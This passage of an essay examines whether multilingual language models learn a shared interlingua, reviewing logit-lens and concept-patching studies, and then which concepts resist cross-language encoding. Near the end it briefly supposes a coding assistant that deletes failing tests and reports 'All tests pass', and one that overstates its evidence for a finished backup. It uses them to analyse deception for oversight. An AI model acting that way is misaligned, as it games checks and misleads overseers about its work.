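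The method is least reliable for a situation unlike any in the collection, because every activation has ten nearest neighbours even if none of them is close. In the collection of 1,024 pictures, Koepke and colleagues found that unrelated items could count as neighbours because nothing closer was available. To notice an unfamiliar case, the overseer would have to check the distances and calibrate them for this particular network, because another network's distances would be a poor guide.

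## Do multilingual language models contain an interlingua?

Nobody gave large language models a code for meaning, yet they now translate between dozens of languages, so they may have learned an interlingua in training. If they did, that would support the first view's claim that the older projects failed because people wrote the code by hand.

A network could also translate without an interlingua. It could learn a separate mapping for each pair of languages, as a transfer system does, or translate everything through English. An experiment is evidence for a learned interlingua only if these alternatives would have produced a different result.

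### Zero-shot translation and the logit lens

Early evidence came from *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Google's researchers trained one network to translate between Portuguese and English and between Spanish and English. The network never saw a Portuguese sentence paired with a Spanish one, yet it could translate Portuguese into Spanish, an ability the researchers called zero-shot translation.

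BLEU rates translation quality from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The zero-shot translations into Spanish scored 24.75, while translating into English and then into Spanish, with two separate networks, scored 30.91. Zero-shot translation from Spanish into Japanese, a much less closely related language, scored 9.14, compared with 18.00 through English.

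The researchers also examined a network's internal states for English, Japanese and Korean. Sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language, which they took as evidence of "a form of interlingua". But in another network, trained only from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish, many zero-shot translations formed a large separate cluster and tended to be worse, so any common code that network had learned did not cover all its sentences.

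In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2, a language model whose training text was 89.7% English, translates by way of English. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its last step turns the final layer's activation into a probability for every possible token. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from a middle layer to see which token that activation would produce.

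When Llama-2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens decoded its middle layers as "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating through English. Much of each middle-layer activation has little effect on the choice of the next word, so the logit lens can't show what that part contains.

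### How concept patching works

The logit lens shows which words an activation resembles, not how the model uses it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, therefore developed a form of activation patching for concepts. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate it with the concepts "mill" and "skirt":

1. The researchers ask a model to translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian.
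2. In each case, they record the activations at the end of the word to be translated, such as the Spanish "molino", from a chosen layer onwards.
3. They average these activations over all the language pairs.
4. They ask the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt", "seelik", into French, and replace the activations at the end of "seelik" with the averages.
5. They check whether the model writes "moulin", the French word for "mill".

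The averages come from prompts that contain no Estonian or French. If the model outputs "moulin", the averages must contain the concept in a form the model can use to write French.

Averaging makes the test more demanding. Suppose that each activation is the sum of one part for the concept and one for the language:

```
molino  = mill + Spanish
młyn    = mill + Polish
average = mill + (Spanish + Polish) / 2
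```

If a model uses the same concept of a mill in every language, averaging its representations across languages keeps the concept and blurs only the language. If it had separate Spanish and Polish concepts, averaging would mix them, and translation should get worse. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging improved translation in Llama-2 and the other models they tested.

In another experiment, they took an activation from a prompt for translating "book" from German into Italian. They inserted it at the end of a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese, trying one layer at a time. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. In a few middle layers, the model wrote "lemon" in Italian, and in later layers it wrote "book" in Italian. The model determined the output language in earlier layers than the concept, so the two could change separately.

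These results are evidence that the model doesn't rely only on separate routes for each pair of languages. They are weaker evidence against translation through English, because if every activation for "mill" contained the English word, the average would contain it too, and the test would still succeed.

### When the shared concepts appear in training

Körner and colleagues applied the test to 26 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. An answer counted as correct only if the model wrote the whole expected word, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

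At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, patching worked at least as well as asking the model to translate the same noun. Körner and colleagues concluded that a shared concept space appears early in training and then improves. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of training. But patching only had to match the model's own translations, which were poor at that stage, and many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish.

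They also tried activations from a prompt in which the model merely copied an English word. If the shared space were simply English, these activations should have worked best for every output language. They did at first when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian they worked no better, and sometimes worse, than averages that came from other languages and included no English prompts. This is some of the best evidence that EuroLLM does more than translate through English.

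The output language's share of the training data affected how much patching improved translation. The improvement was largest into English, which made up half of the data for most of the training, smaller into Chinese (3–4%) and smallest into Russian (2–3%). The input language mattered much less, as one would expect if the inserted activations already encoded the word's meaning.

In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers switched from translations paired mainly with English to translations aligned across many languages. The model's translation then improved, particularly for languages with little data, such as Estonian and Finnish. The developers also added more high-quality text at that point, so the aligned translations may not be the only cause.

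#### What the manual check found

Native speakers of the output languages labelled the model's answers, covering all the English and Chinese ones and some of the Russian ones. Wrong answers were often close in meaning, such as "dress" for "skirt". But some of the apparent gains came from changes in behaviour, not from better translation:

- The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model sometimes wrote "avocado", but with patching it wrote the expected "attorney". Other languages use different words for the two, so the average favoured the meaning they had in common.
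- The model copied the French "tour" as the English word "tour". Patching made it write the correct word, "tower".

In the first case "avocado" was also a correct translation, but the dictionary of expected answers did not include it. Averaging over languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only one of them. This helps when researchers know which meaning they want, but an overseer might need to know that the model represented both.

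Patching also did worse than ordinary translation on the rarest French and Spanish words, probably because the model's representations of rare concepts match less closely across languages.

Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, one word at a time. A shared representation of nouns such as "mill" and "skirt" would not have solved the older projects' problems with tense and modality. Two larger models, OLMo-2 7B and Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results with English as the output language. Apertus had been trained on 210 billion tokens by its first available checkpoint, which was too late to show when its shared concepts appeared.

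### The interlingua hypothesis

Translating whole sentences is a harder test. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models turn a source sentence into features that belong to no particular language or task, then write the target sentence from those features. The paper tests three predictions, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and on Aya-23-8B, which was trained specifically for many languages.

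#### Predicting translation scores

If a model uses a common code, its score for a pair of languages should depend on how well it reads the source language and how well it writes the target language. The particular combination should add little:

```
score(S → T) ≈ overall average + a(S) + b(T)
```

Suppose the overall average is 20, scores from Turkish are usually 2 points lower, and scores into French are usually 8 points higher. The formula then predicts 26 for Turkish to French. Brinton and colleagues tried several ways to measure competence in each language. The table shows R², the share of the variation in BLEU scores that the formula explains:

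| Measure of competence | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising grammatical sentences | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Answering general-knowledge questions | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| The language's average BLEU scores as source and target | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The last row is a less independent test than the general-knowledge questions, because its averages come from the same BLEU scores that the formula has to predict. It still shows that effects specific to a language pair can explain at most 7% of the variation for Llama and 12% for Aya.

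Brinton and colleagues also added the product of the two languages' competence scores as a term, which raised R² by 0.002 or less in the comparison with general-knowledge questions. This is a weak test, because a product of two general scores cannot represent a special advantage for a related pair such as Spanish and Portuguese. A model that translated everything through English could also fit the formula, since its scores would depend on one step into English and one step out.

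#### Attention heads that serve several tasks

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Brinton and colleagues measured how much more likely a correct translation became when the model was given the right source sentence instead of an unrelated one. They then estimated how much each head contributed to this increase for all 56 translation directions between eight languages.

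Many of the same heads were important across translation directions, and some were among the top 20 in every direction. This would be surprising if the model had a separate mechanism for each language pair. When the researchers disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language, BLEU fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. Disabling the helpful heads also made the model worse at telling right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, and did so more than disabling random heads.

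The grammar results give weaker evidence that translation shares its machinery with other tasks. Disabling the translation heads reduced Llama's preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092, compared with 0.069 for random heads. For Aya, disabling random heads had the larger effect. The evidence for shared machinery therefore comes mainly from the general-knowledge questions. Even there, a head might help with both translation and question answering just by carrying information to where the model uses it, without representing any concept.

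#### Training on one language at a time

If a model already has a common code, it should be able to learn to translate a new language mostly by reading ordinary text in that language. Brinton and colleagues gave Llama and TinyAya-3B, a smaller Aya model, further training on Xhosa, a South African language. One version of each model read unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. The other read Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. The last column compares the gain from unpaired text with the gain from paired sentences:

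| Direction and model | BLEU before | Unpaired text | Paired sentences | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English, Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Xhosa to English, TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| English to Xhosa, Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| English to Xhosa, TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The results for translation into English are strong evidence that a model can connect a language to what it has already learned without new translations. Translation into Xhosa remained very poor with either kind of training, so the percentages for that direction mean little. The comparison may also slightly favour unpaired text. Both versions were trained on 100 million tokens, but much of the paired text was English, so the version trained on unpaired text probably got more Xhosa.

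All three tests use BLEU, which compares a translation's words with those of a reference translation, so it can give a low score to a good translation with different wording. Brinton and colleagues found that the target language affected scores much more than the source language did, and they accept that this may partly reflect how BLEU works. They also expect models to use some mechanisms specific to translation alongside a common code.

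Brinton and colleagues make no claim about the original training data, but say that translated text may have been necessary for the models to learn shared representations. If so, the models learned partly from human translators, much as the DLT team had planned with its Bilingual Knowledge Bank. The result would still be a learned interlingua, but it would be weaker evidence that the world alone leads different learners to the same concepts. Separately trained models test that claim better, and *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that a simple rotation could transfer facts from an English model to a German one.

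Other evidence suggests that models share only part of their knowledge across languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that making a model forget a fact in one language often made it partly forget the fact in others, but unevenly.

### How far the shared space leans towards English

A common code can still favour one language, as the Universal Networking Language did with its English headwords. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens on four models as they wrote sentences in French, German, Dutch and Chinese. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but grammatical words such as "du" did not. In Chinese sentences, the share of words that first appeared in English ranged from 41% in an Aya model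 to 71% in Gemma-2.

They also tested this by adding steering vectors to the models' activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes the output towards a topic, such as animals. When the output was not in English, vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. This result does not depend on the logit lens, but the English vectors may have worked better simply because the models had learned English best.

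How strongly models appear to lean toward English depends on the method used to measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the logit lens with a method that matches each activation to the language whose typical activations it most resembles. On the same activations, the logit lens found considerably more English. In the two models whose training they could follow, the methods seldom agreed on the main language at any stage of training. Nobody knows the true answer, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

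Bayazit and colleagues found that, in translation between languages other than English, English words consistently competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports from earlier work that models adapted to Japanese tend to fall back on Japanese instead. The bias towards one language therefore seems to come from the mix of training data rather than from anything that makes English especially suitable as a common code.

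When an overseer reads a model's middle-layer activations as English words, "flower" may be only the closest English word for the concept they represent, so the overseer should allow for a difference in meaning.

### Concepts that some or all languages lack

The patching experiments used concepts that every language in the test has a word for. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study concepts such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

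In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied 19 Korean and 27 English emotion words that have no one-word equivalent in the other language. Using models trained on both languages, they measured how closely the model's representation of each word matched its nearest neighbour in the other language. In at least 94% of 4,000 versions of the analysis, these words matched less closely than words that do have an equivalent. The versions are not independent, because they reuse the same few words and models. Still, the result suggests that the models do not simply merge such a word with its nearest translation, and that a shared space can hold some concepts that only one language has a word for.

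Researchers could not use a patching test to study a concept that no human language has, because they would have no word to prompt the model with and no expected word to look for in its answer. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so a code shared by many languages may mostly contain what their speakers have in common. Such a code is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts, but it does not rule out other concepts, such as the one behind the machine-only use of "lack".

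One of Dumas and colleagues' experiments could be adapted to look for them. The team inserted averaged activations where a model expected a word to define, and the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for the word itself. Researchers could do the same with an activation they don't understand but, unlike Dumas and colleagues, they would have no dictionary definitions to check the result against.

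## Which concepts resisted universal encoding?

Some concepts were much harder than others to put into a common code, even among those people already have words for. In some cases the code lacked a distinction that its builders could easily add. In others the code had the distinction, but the source text did not supply the information needed to apply it, or encoders applied it differently.

### Words that cover different ranges

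English uses the verb "land" both for a plane on a runway and for soldiers on a beach. Russian uses one verb for arriving from the air (*prizemlit'sya*) and another for coming ashore from the water (*vysadit'sya*). English also has one verb for marrying, while the Russian verb traditionally depends on whether the spouse is a woman or a man.

The Universal Networking Language dealt with such differences mainly through restrictions, the notes in brackets after a headword, as Boguslavsky explains. In a simplified notation, a Russian dictionary could contain:

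```
marry(obj>woman)  →  zhenit'sya
marry(obj>man)    →  vykhodit' zamuzh
```

This works well from Russian into English, because the English generator can ignore the restriction. In the other direction, the source text may lack information that the code can express. For example, "My cousin married a doctor" does not indicate the sex of either person. The encoder can leave the restriction out, but then the Russian generator has to guess or search the rest of the text.

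### Distinctions that a grammar requires

A Spanish speaker can say "los estudiantes tenemos que trabajar", literally "the students have to work". The ending of *tenemos* means "we", so the speaker is one of the students, and the natural English translation is "we students have to work". An encoder who records only students, an obligation and work will cause the English generator to produce a sentence about other people.

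Turkish verbs can show how the speaker knows something. Someone who saw Ahmet arrive says "Ahmet geldi". Someone who only heard about it, or who noticed his coat in the hall, says "Ahmet gelmiş". Linguists call such forms evidentials. The English sentence "Ahmet arrived" doesn't show the speaker's evidence, so a translator into Turkish has to find it elsewhere or choose a form that may be wrong.

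Forms of respect cause the same difficulty. UNL had an attribute for politeness, but a single attribute would not be enough for Japanese. A Japanese employee talking to a customer uses respectful verbs for what the customer does and humble ones for what the employee's own manager does. The code would have to record who is showing respect to whom, and an English source text usually gives only hints.

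Builders can add attributes for all of this, much as Hovy's microtheories were supposed to cover tense and definiteness. But everyone who encodes a text must then choose a value for each added attribute, even if their own language doesn't mark the distinction. KANT could prompt the author for some of these values, but a program translating an old newspaper has no author to consult.

### Actions and roles

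To encode "Peter ate an orange", it is enough to mark Peter as the agent and the orange as the object. Many other phrases have no obvious roles. In the 2002 paper on UNL's vocabulary, Boguslavsky looked at texts that teams from 14 countries had encoded with the 41 relations then available, and found many mismatches:

| Phrase | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| base on respect | place | basis for comparison |
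| freedom for all | purpose | beneficiary |
| bottleneck for the flow of information | purpose | object |

Some encoders followed the wording instead of the meaning. They marked the nations in "relations among nations" as a place, presumably because "among" often describes a location. Other choices were hard to explain. In "Nothing prevents members from discussing this problem", one encoder made the members the beneficiary and the discussion a final state.

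Boguslavsky mainly blamed the attempt to describe all such links with a small set of roles, rather than the encoders. After decades of trying, the labels for many links were still largely arbitrary. Boguslavsky proposed listing each verb's roles in the dictionary. If the entry for "prevent" specifies a label for the person prevented, every encoder will use it, even if it is a poor description. The code would then be consistent by convention, and encoders would not have to agree on which role fits each situation.

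Even a list of roles leaves some ambiguity. In one of Boguslavsky's examples, a woman is afraid of going out alone after dark because the neighbourhood is unsafe. UNL's relation for reasons fits both what she fears (going out) and why she fears it (the unsafe neighbourhood). The French team's earlier proposal to mark which links belong to the verb's own list of roles would separate the two.

Other verbs caused trouble because they have almost no meaning of their own. An English speaker gives a lecture, but a Russian speaker "reads" one. In Russian, an army "carries" heavy losses and a person "receives" a shower. A Russian encoder who followed the usual practice would create the universal word `carry(obj>loss)`, which probably only Russian speakers would understand. Boguslavsky recommended using an idea from the linguist Igor Mel'čuk, in which the code has one abstract entry for doing or undergoing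 whatever the noun describes, and each language's dictionary lists the verb to use with each noun. Encoders would then not have to translate "give" or "read" in these phrases, where the verbs do not stand for concepts.

### Kinship and space

English speakers call all their parents' brothers "uncle". Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia, has three words:

```
eahki   =  father's elder brother
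čeahci  =  father's younger brother
eanu    =  mother's brother
```

An English speaker can understand these concepts at once but has no ordinary word for any of them. Linguists call this a lexical gap. Some researchers count a concept as a gap whenever a language has no single word for it. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which a fixed expression such as "elder brother" also fills the gap, but a free combination such as "father's elder brother" does not.

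One research team built a small interlingua for kinship terms by combining a few features, such as the relative's sex, the speaker's sex, who is older, and the chain of parents, children and siblings between the two people. Most combinations have no name in any language, so the team kept only the 198 concepts for which they had evidence of a word somewhere. They then identified 37,370 gaps in 699 languages, where a gap means that a language has no word for one of these concepts. Their inferences agreed closely with an anthropologist's earlier records where the two could be compared, with a chance-corrected score of 0.89.

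*Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) describes how speakers of two languages found gaps in their vocabularies by comparing word lists. They identified 1,532 Arabic concepts without an English word and 608 English concepts without an Arabic one. The researchers chose subjects in which cultures differ, so these totals do not show what share of the vocabulary is affected. Linked wordnets, which connect dictionaries of word senses in several languages, had recorded far fewer gaps. Khishigsuren and colleagues give totals of about 1,000 for Italian and 300 for Hebrew, across all subjects.

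Gaps can produce serious mistakes. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues asked Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me". The Hungarian, Japanese and Mongolian translations meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". The Korean translation also implied that the speaker was male. A Hungarian translator could have used the word for "sibling", which loses a little information but adds nothing false. Mongolian has no such word, but the sentence makes clear that the brother is younger.

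A hand-built code would have helped here, since it could represent "brother" without specifying older or younger and let the generator search the sentence for that information. Kinship terms are among the most varied vocabulary, yet they were among the easiest to encode because a few features distinguish nearly all of them.

Spatial words lack such an obvious set of features. English speakers put a ring on a finger and a book in a tight-fitting case. Korean speakers can use the same verb, *kkita*, for both, because both involve a close fit. A code with only "in" and "on" can't express that closeness, and adding tightness does not help with languages whose spatial words depend on shape or on direction along a river. UNL's encoders could also sometimes choose whether to write a preposition of place as a relation or as a separate concept, so two correct encodings might not match.

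### Terms that an institution defines

Some terms have meanings set by an institution. The Electronic Multilingual Terminological Dictionary's *Sustainable Development* quotes the United Nations definition of 1987, which requires development to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". An encoder who combines the concepts "sustainable" and "development" expresses only development that can continue. A mining town that could keep growing for a century might fit that description and still leave later generations without clean water.

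Legal terms can lose even more meaning. In English contract law, "consideration" is what each party gives or promises in return for the other's promise. A program that encodes the everyday sense will translate "invalid for lack of consideration" as "invalid for lack of careful thought".

The solution is to store the whole term as one entry with its official definition. UNL allowed headwords of several words, such as Martins's example `apple tree(icl>tree)`, and KANT kept an approved list of technical vocabulary. These terms are fairly easy to encode once someone has recognised them, but people may still use them differently. *Sustainable Development in the British and Russian Linguacultures* (2025) compared how British and Russian companies presented the idea in their reports from 2013 to 2020, and found both shared and country-specific features.

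### Words that depend on the situation

A waiter who says the soup is coming soon means minutes, while a geologist who says a volcano will erupt soon may mean thousands of years. A code can contain a concept called "soon", but a reader needs to know the situation to understand what the sentence implies. A host who tells a guest "The last train leaves soon" may also be suggesting that the guest should go.

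Farwell, Dorr and colleagues (2009) discuss the project in which annotators labelled news articles with concepts. In *Interlingual annotation of multilingual text corpora and FrameNet*, they conclude that combining the meanings of a sentence's parts does not give what people intuitively take the sentence to mean. To get that meaning, a reader also needs to know when and where the sentence was said, and why the speaker said it. The travel systems of the 1990s partly avoided this difficulty by recording what the speaker was trying to do, which was feasible because hotel guests have a limited number of aims.

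Labels for the parts of a neural network have the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) points out that natural languages are vague and ambiguous, and that people use context to settle what a phrase means. If a researcher labels a neuron "large numbers", a reader can't tell whether the neuron should respond to 500. The paper suggests that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. A rule such as "greater than 1,000" is easier to test, but it may be false, because the neuron might respond to 500 lottery winners and not to 5,000 grains of rice.

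### Emotion words

Dictionaries translate "love" into Hungarian as *szerelem*, but *szerelem* is romantic, and what a Hungarian parent feels for a child is *szeretet*. A code can easily include both, but differences between words are harder to notice when translators treat the words as equivalents.

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, looked for such differences in 2,474 languages by examining cases where a language has one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. For each of 20 language families, they grouped 24 emotion concepts by which ones shared words, then compared the groupings. A score of 1 means that two families group the concepts identically, and 0 means that they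 agree no more than expected by chance.

Comparisons between language families scored an average of 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Some of the low scores came from families with few shared words, but when the researchers kept only the comparisons that clearly exceeded chance, emotions still scored lower than colours, at 0.22 compared with 0.41. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, some of which are spoken nearby.

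Jackson and colleagues also found that, across language families, whether an emotion is pleasant and how strongly it arouses the body predicted the groupings much better than four other qualities, such as dominance or certainty. The designers of an interlingua could therefore mark a feeling as unpleasant and intense with some confidence that speakers of other languages make the same distinctions, but those two labels would not be enough to tell anger from fear.

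Shared words are indirect evidence of what people feel, however. English speakers use "blue" for both a colour and a mood without confusing them. Jackson and colleagues' results are better evidence that associations between emotions vary than that people in different places feel different emotions.

The bilingual language models that Jung and colleagues studied contain some trace of these differences. A simple classifier, based on how closely each emotion word matched its nearest neighbour in the other language, correctly flagged 18 of 19 Korean words and 26 of 27 English words that have no one-word equivalent. It missed "lovesick", possibly because the models split the word into pieces, and a Korean word that can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory". The classifier also flagged some ordinary words by mistake, so it is useful for listing candidates, but bilingual speakers would still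 need to check them. Jung and colleagues also report earlier work in which models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words without an English equivalent.

### How closely everyday words align

Counting missing words doesn't show whether words that dictionaries give as translations of each other are used alike. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) measured how similarly such words are used for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. They represented each word by a list of numbers that a program learned from the contexts in which the word appears in that language's Wikipedia.

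The comparison of "beautiful" with the French "beau" uses the 100 English words most similar to "beautiful" and their French translations. For example, "colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but its translation "multicolore" has a similarity of only 0.22 to "beau". The alignment of the two words is the correlation between the English similarities and the French ones, averaged with the correlation found by starting from French instead. The alignment is 1 if both words have the same pattern of neighbours.

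| Concept | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Common words for numbers, time and relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

These scores are less alarming than they look, since even English words aligned with themselves at only 0.53 on average when the researchers compared two different collections of English text. The order is still surprising, because the researchers found no significant relationship between how concrete a word was and how well it aligned. "Feather" and "branch" should be near the top if words were labels for things that everyone can see. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst, which fits UNL's trouble with actions and roles.

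Words for relatives also aligned surprisingly well, given that they have tens of thousands of gaps. The gap count and the alignment study measure different things, because the study used only concepts for which dictionaries list a word in many languages, such as "daughter" and "aunt". These words belong to a compact system in which a few features, such as sex and generation, determine how each term relates to the others. Number words are similar, because five has the same relation to ten in any language that counts in tens. A language may lack a word for "father's younger brother", but people can still place the concept exactly within the kinship system.

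A low score for "feather" may mean only that French and English encyclopedias mention feathers in different contexts, not that speakers disagree about what feathers are. Thompson and colleagues checked their measure against people's ratings of 201 Dutch and English translation pairs and found a correlation of 0.33, so the measure captures only part of what people mean by a good translation. They argue that the differences are not random noise, because languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, even after accounting for shared history and geographic distance. This is good evidence that culture affects how people use words, but weaker evidence that an interlingua needs several concepts of a feather.

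The result on concreteness is also disputed. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. They found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, and that languages differed less in how they arrange the words within a subject than in how they relate one subject to another. Both studies found that meanings differ more between distant cultures, so this finding is better supported than any ranking of concrete and abstract words.

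### Explaining hard words with simple ones

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka defends universal concepts. She argues that complex words differ between languages, but people can explain all of them with a small set of simple meanings that every language can express. She calls these meanings semantic primes, and the restricted language built from them the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM). The list has about 65 primes, or 64 according to *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023). They include SOMEONE, DO, KNOW, WANT, GOOD and BECAUSE, and she holds that nobody can define them in simpler terms.

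A paraphrase of "Ana deceived Ben" in this style could be:

```
Ana knew that something was not true
Ana wanted Ben to think that it was true
Ana did something because of this
because Ana did this, Ben thought that it was true
```

The third line has "did" because people can deceive without speaking, for example by leaving an empty wallet where a thief will find it. Changing "did something" to "said this to Ben" and removing the last line gives something close to "Ana lied to Ben", since people can lie without being believed. A translator whose language has one word for deceiving and lying can see which part to add.

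If Wierzbicka is right, the interlingua builders started at the wrong level, trying to list universal words when only the parts of their meanings are universal. Thompson and colleagues accept that their results do not rule this out. The verb "move" aligned poorly although MOVE is one of the primes, but the measurement combined all its senses, including moving house, moving a meeting and finding a film moving, while Wierzbicka's claim concerns only the basic sense.

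Some evidence suggests that not every candidate prime is universal. A study of value words, summarised in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Russian*, used information from native speakers of 15 languages. It concluded that GOOD and BAD do not depend on a particular language, although the range of "bad" is often narrower than that of "good". A closer look at five of the languages suggested that "right" and "true" do vary by language. The usual list of primes still includes TRUE, and the paraphrase of "deceived" uses it three times.

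Critics also doubt that so few elements are enough. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a 1995 doctoral thesis, discusses earlier programs that relied on small sets of primitives, including one with 70. It accepts that a finite set could represent meaning but argues that it would need thousands of elements. Wierzbicka's followers partly concede the point by first defining intermediate words, such as "hand", and then using those in further definitions.

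Even a correct paraphrase may be hard for a machine to use. To translate "deceived", the generator has to match four lines about knowing and wanting to one verb in the target language. Two linguists may also paraphrase the same word differently, as UNL's teams did when they chose different roles for the same phrase. The primes help people explain differences in meaning, but that alone does not give a program a reliable way to encode them.

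Language models could help test paraphrases. Researchers could give a model the four lines without the word and check whether it answers "deceive" in English and a suitable word in other languages. A correct answer would be modest evidence, since the model may have read similar definitions or might guess the word from an incomplete paraphrase. Models are also a poor substitute for speakers of languages with little written text. In *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity*, crowds of speakers did significantly better than language models at finding culture-specific concepts in such languages.

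### "Deceive" and "consent"

An overseer's important questions to a model usually contain words such as "deceive", "harm" and "consent" rather than "uncle" or "feather". These words combine several of the difficulties.

Suppose a coding assistant deletes three tests that its program fails and then reports "All tests pass". The report is true, but whether it is deceptive depends on context, including what the reader knows and what the assistant was trying to achieve. If the reader had asked for the three tests to be removed, the same report would be honest.

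Words for deceiving also vary in what they cover. The Russian verb *obmanut'* can mean deceiving someone, cheating a customer or disappointing someone's hopes, so Russian-speaking and English-speaking overseers might sort the same reports differently. English speakers also say that a mirage deceived a traveller, although a mirage has no intentions. If researchers label a feature "deception", readers need to know whether the label implies an intent to mislead.

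Evidentials add a case of deception that English speakers could easily overlook. An assistant that has only read a message saying a backup finished might report this in Turkish with the verb form for something it has checked. That would mislead the reader about its evidence, even if the backup did finish. A definition of deception that considers only the event would not cover this. The English sentence "I checked that the backup finished" makes the same claim in separate words, so a code that records how the speaker knows would help in both languages.

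"Deceive" can still be encoded. The paraphrase with Ana and Ben covers the case of the deleted tests if the untrue "something" is that the program works. It also distinguishes the assistant from the mirage, because only the assistant could know and want things in the required sense.

"Consent" is harder to break into simple parts because institutions have fixed much of its meaning. Suppose a health app asks a 14-year-old girl to let it share her records with a research company, and she taps "OK" without reading the text. She has agreed in the everyday sense, but European data protection law also requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For many online services, the law lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent alone, so the same tap can count as consent in one country and not in another.

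An entry such as `consent(icl>agree)` would lose these conditions if a generator translated it with the target language's word for "agreed". The Russian *soglasie* covers both consent and agreement between opinions, so a Russian reader might not notice the loss. As with "sustainable development", the remedy is to keep the whole term and state which law defines it. Consent under European data protection law and consent to surgery would then have separate entries, and the overseer would have to say which one the question is about.

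Encoders also need to agree on roles. The girl consents, the company wants the records, and the app sends them. If encoders disagree about whether the company or the app is the agent, a question about who acted without consent could get the wrong answer. Boguslavsky's dictionary of roles would prevent this if all the encoders used it.

For "harm", an overseer would also want to know whether a model uses the same concept in every language. Researchers could look for a steering vector that makes a model refuse English requests, then check whether it also makes the model refuse Korean ones. If it does, the two languages probably share a mechanism for refusing, but different requests might trigger it in each. For example, the model could treat a question about medicines as dangerous in English and harmless in Korean. To test the concept of harm, researchers would have to compare the model's internal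 states for the same requests in both languages, before it decides how to answer.

### Hard to encode or merely disputed

A concept can be easy to encode even if people often argue about how to apply it, as they do with harm and deception. Speakers of all 15 languages in the study of value words had a concept of GOOD, though they presumably disagree about which films, laws and people are good. People can also agree on how to apply a concept that is hard to encode. Nobody in a Northern Sami family disputes who is a *čeahci*, but English has no word for one.

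| Concept | Hard to encode? | Disputed in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | No | No |
| Father's younger brother | Only in one word, and only in some languages | Rarely |
| Good | Apparently not | Often |
| Consent | Yes, unless the encoder names the law or practice | Often |

One way to tell the two problems apart is to give people all the facts and see who still disagrees. If Russian speakers agree among themselves that a case counts as *obmanut'*, and English speakers agree among themselves that it is not deception, the two words cover different cases and a better code can record the difference. If speakers of the same language still disagree, adding dictionary entries will not settle the disagreement. For example, two English-speaking doctors may know exactly what a patient read, understood and signed, and still disagree about whether the patient was too frightened to consent freely.

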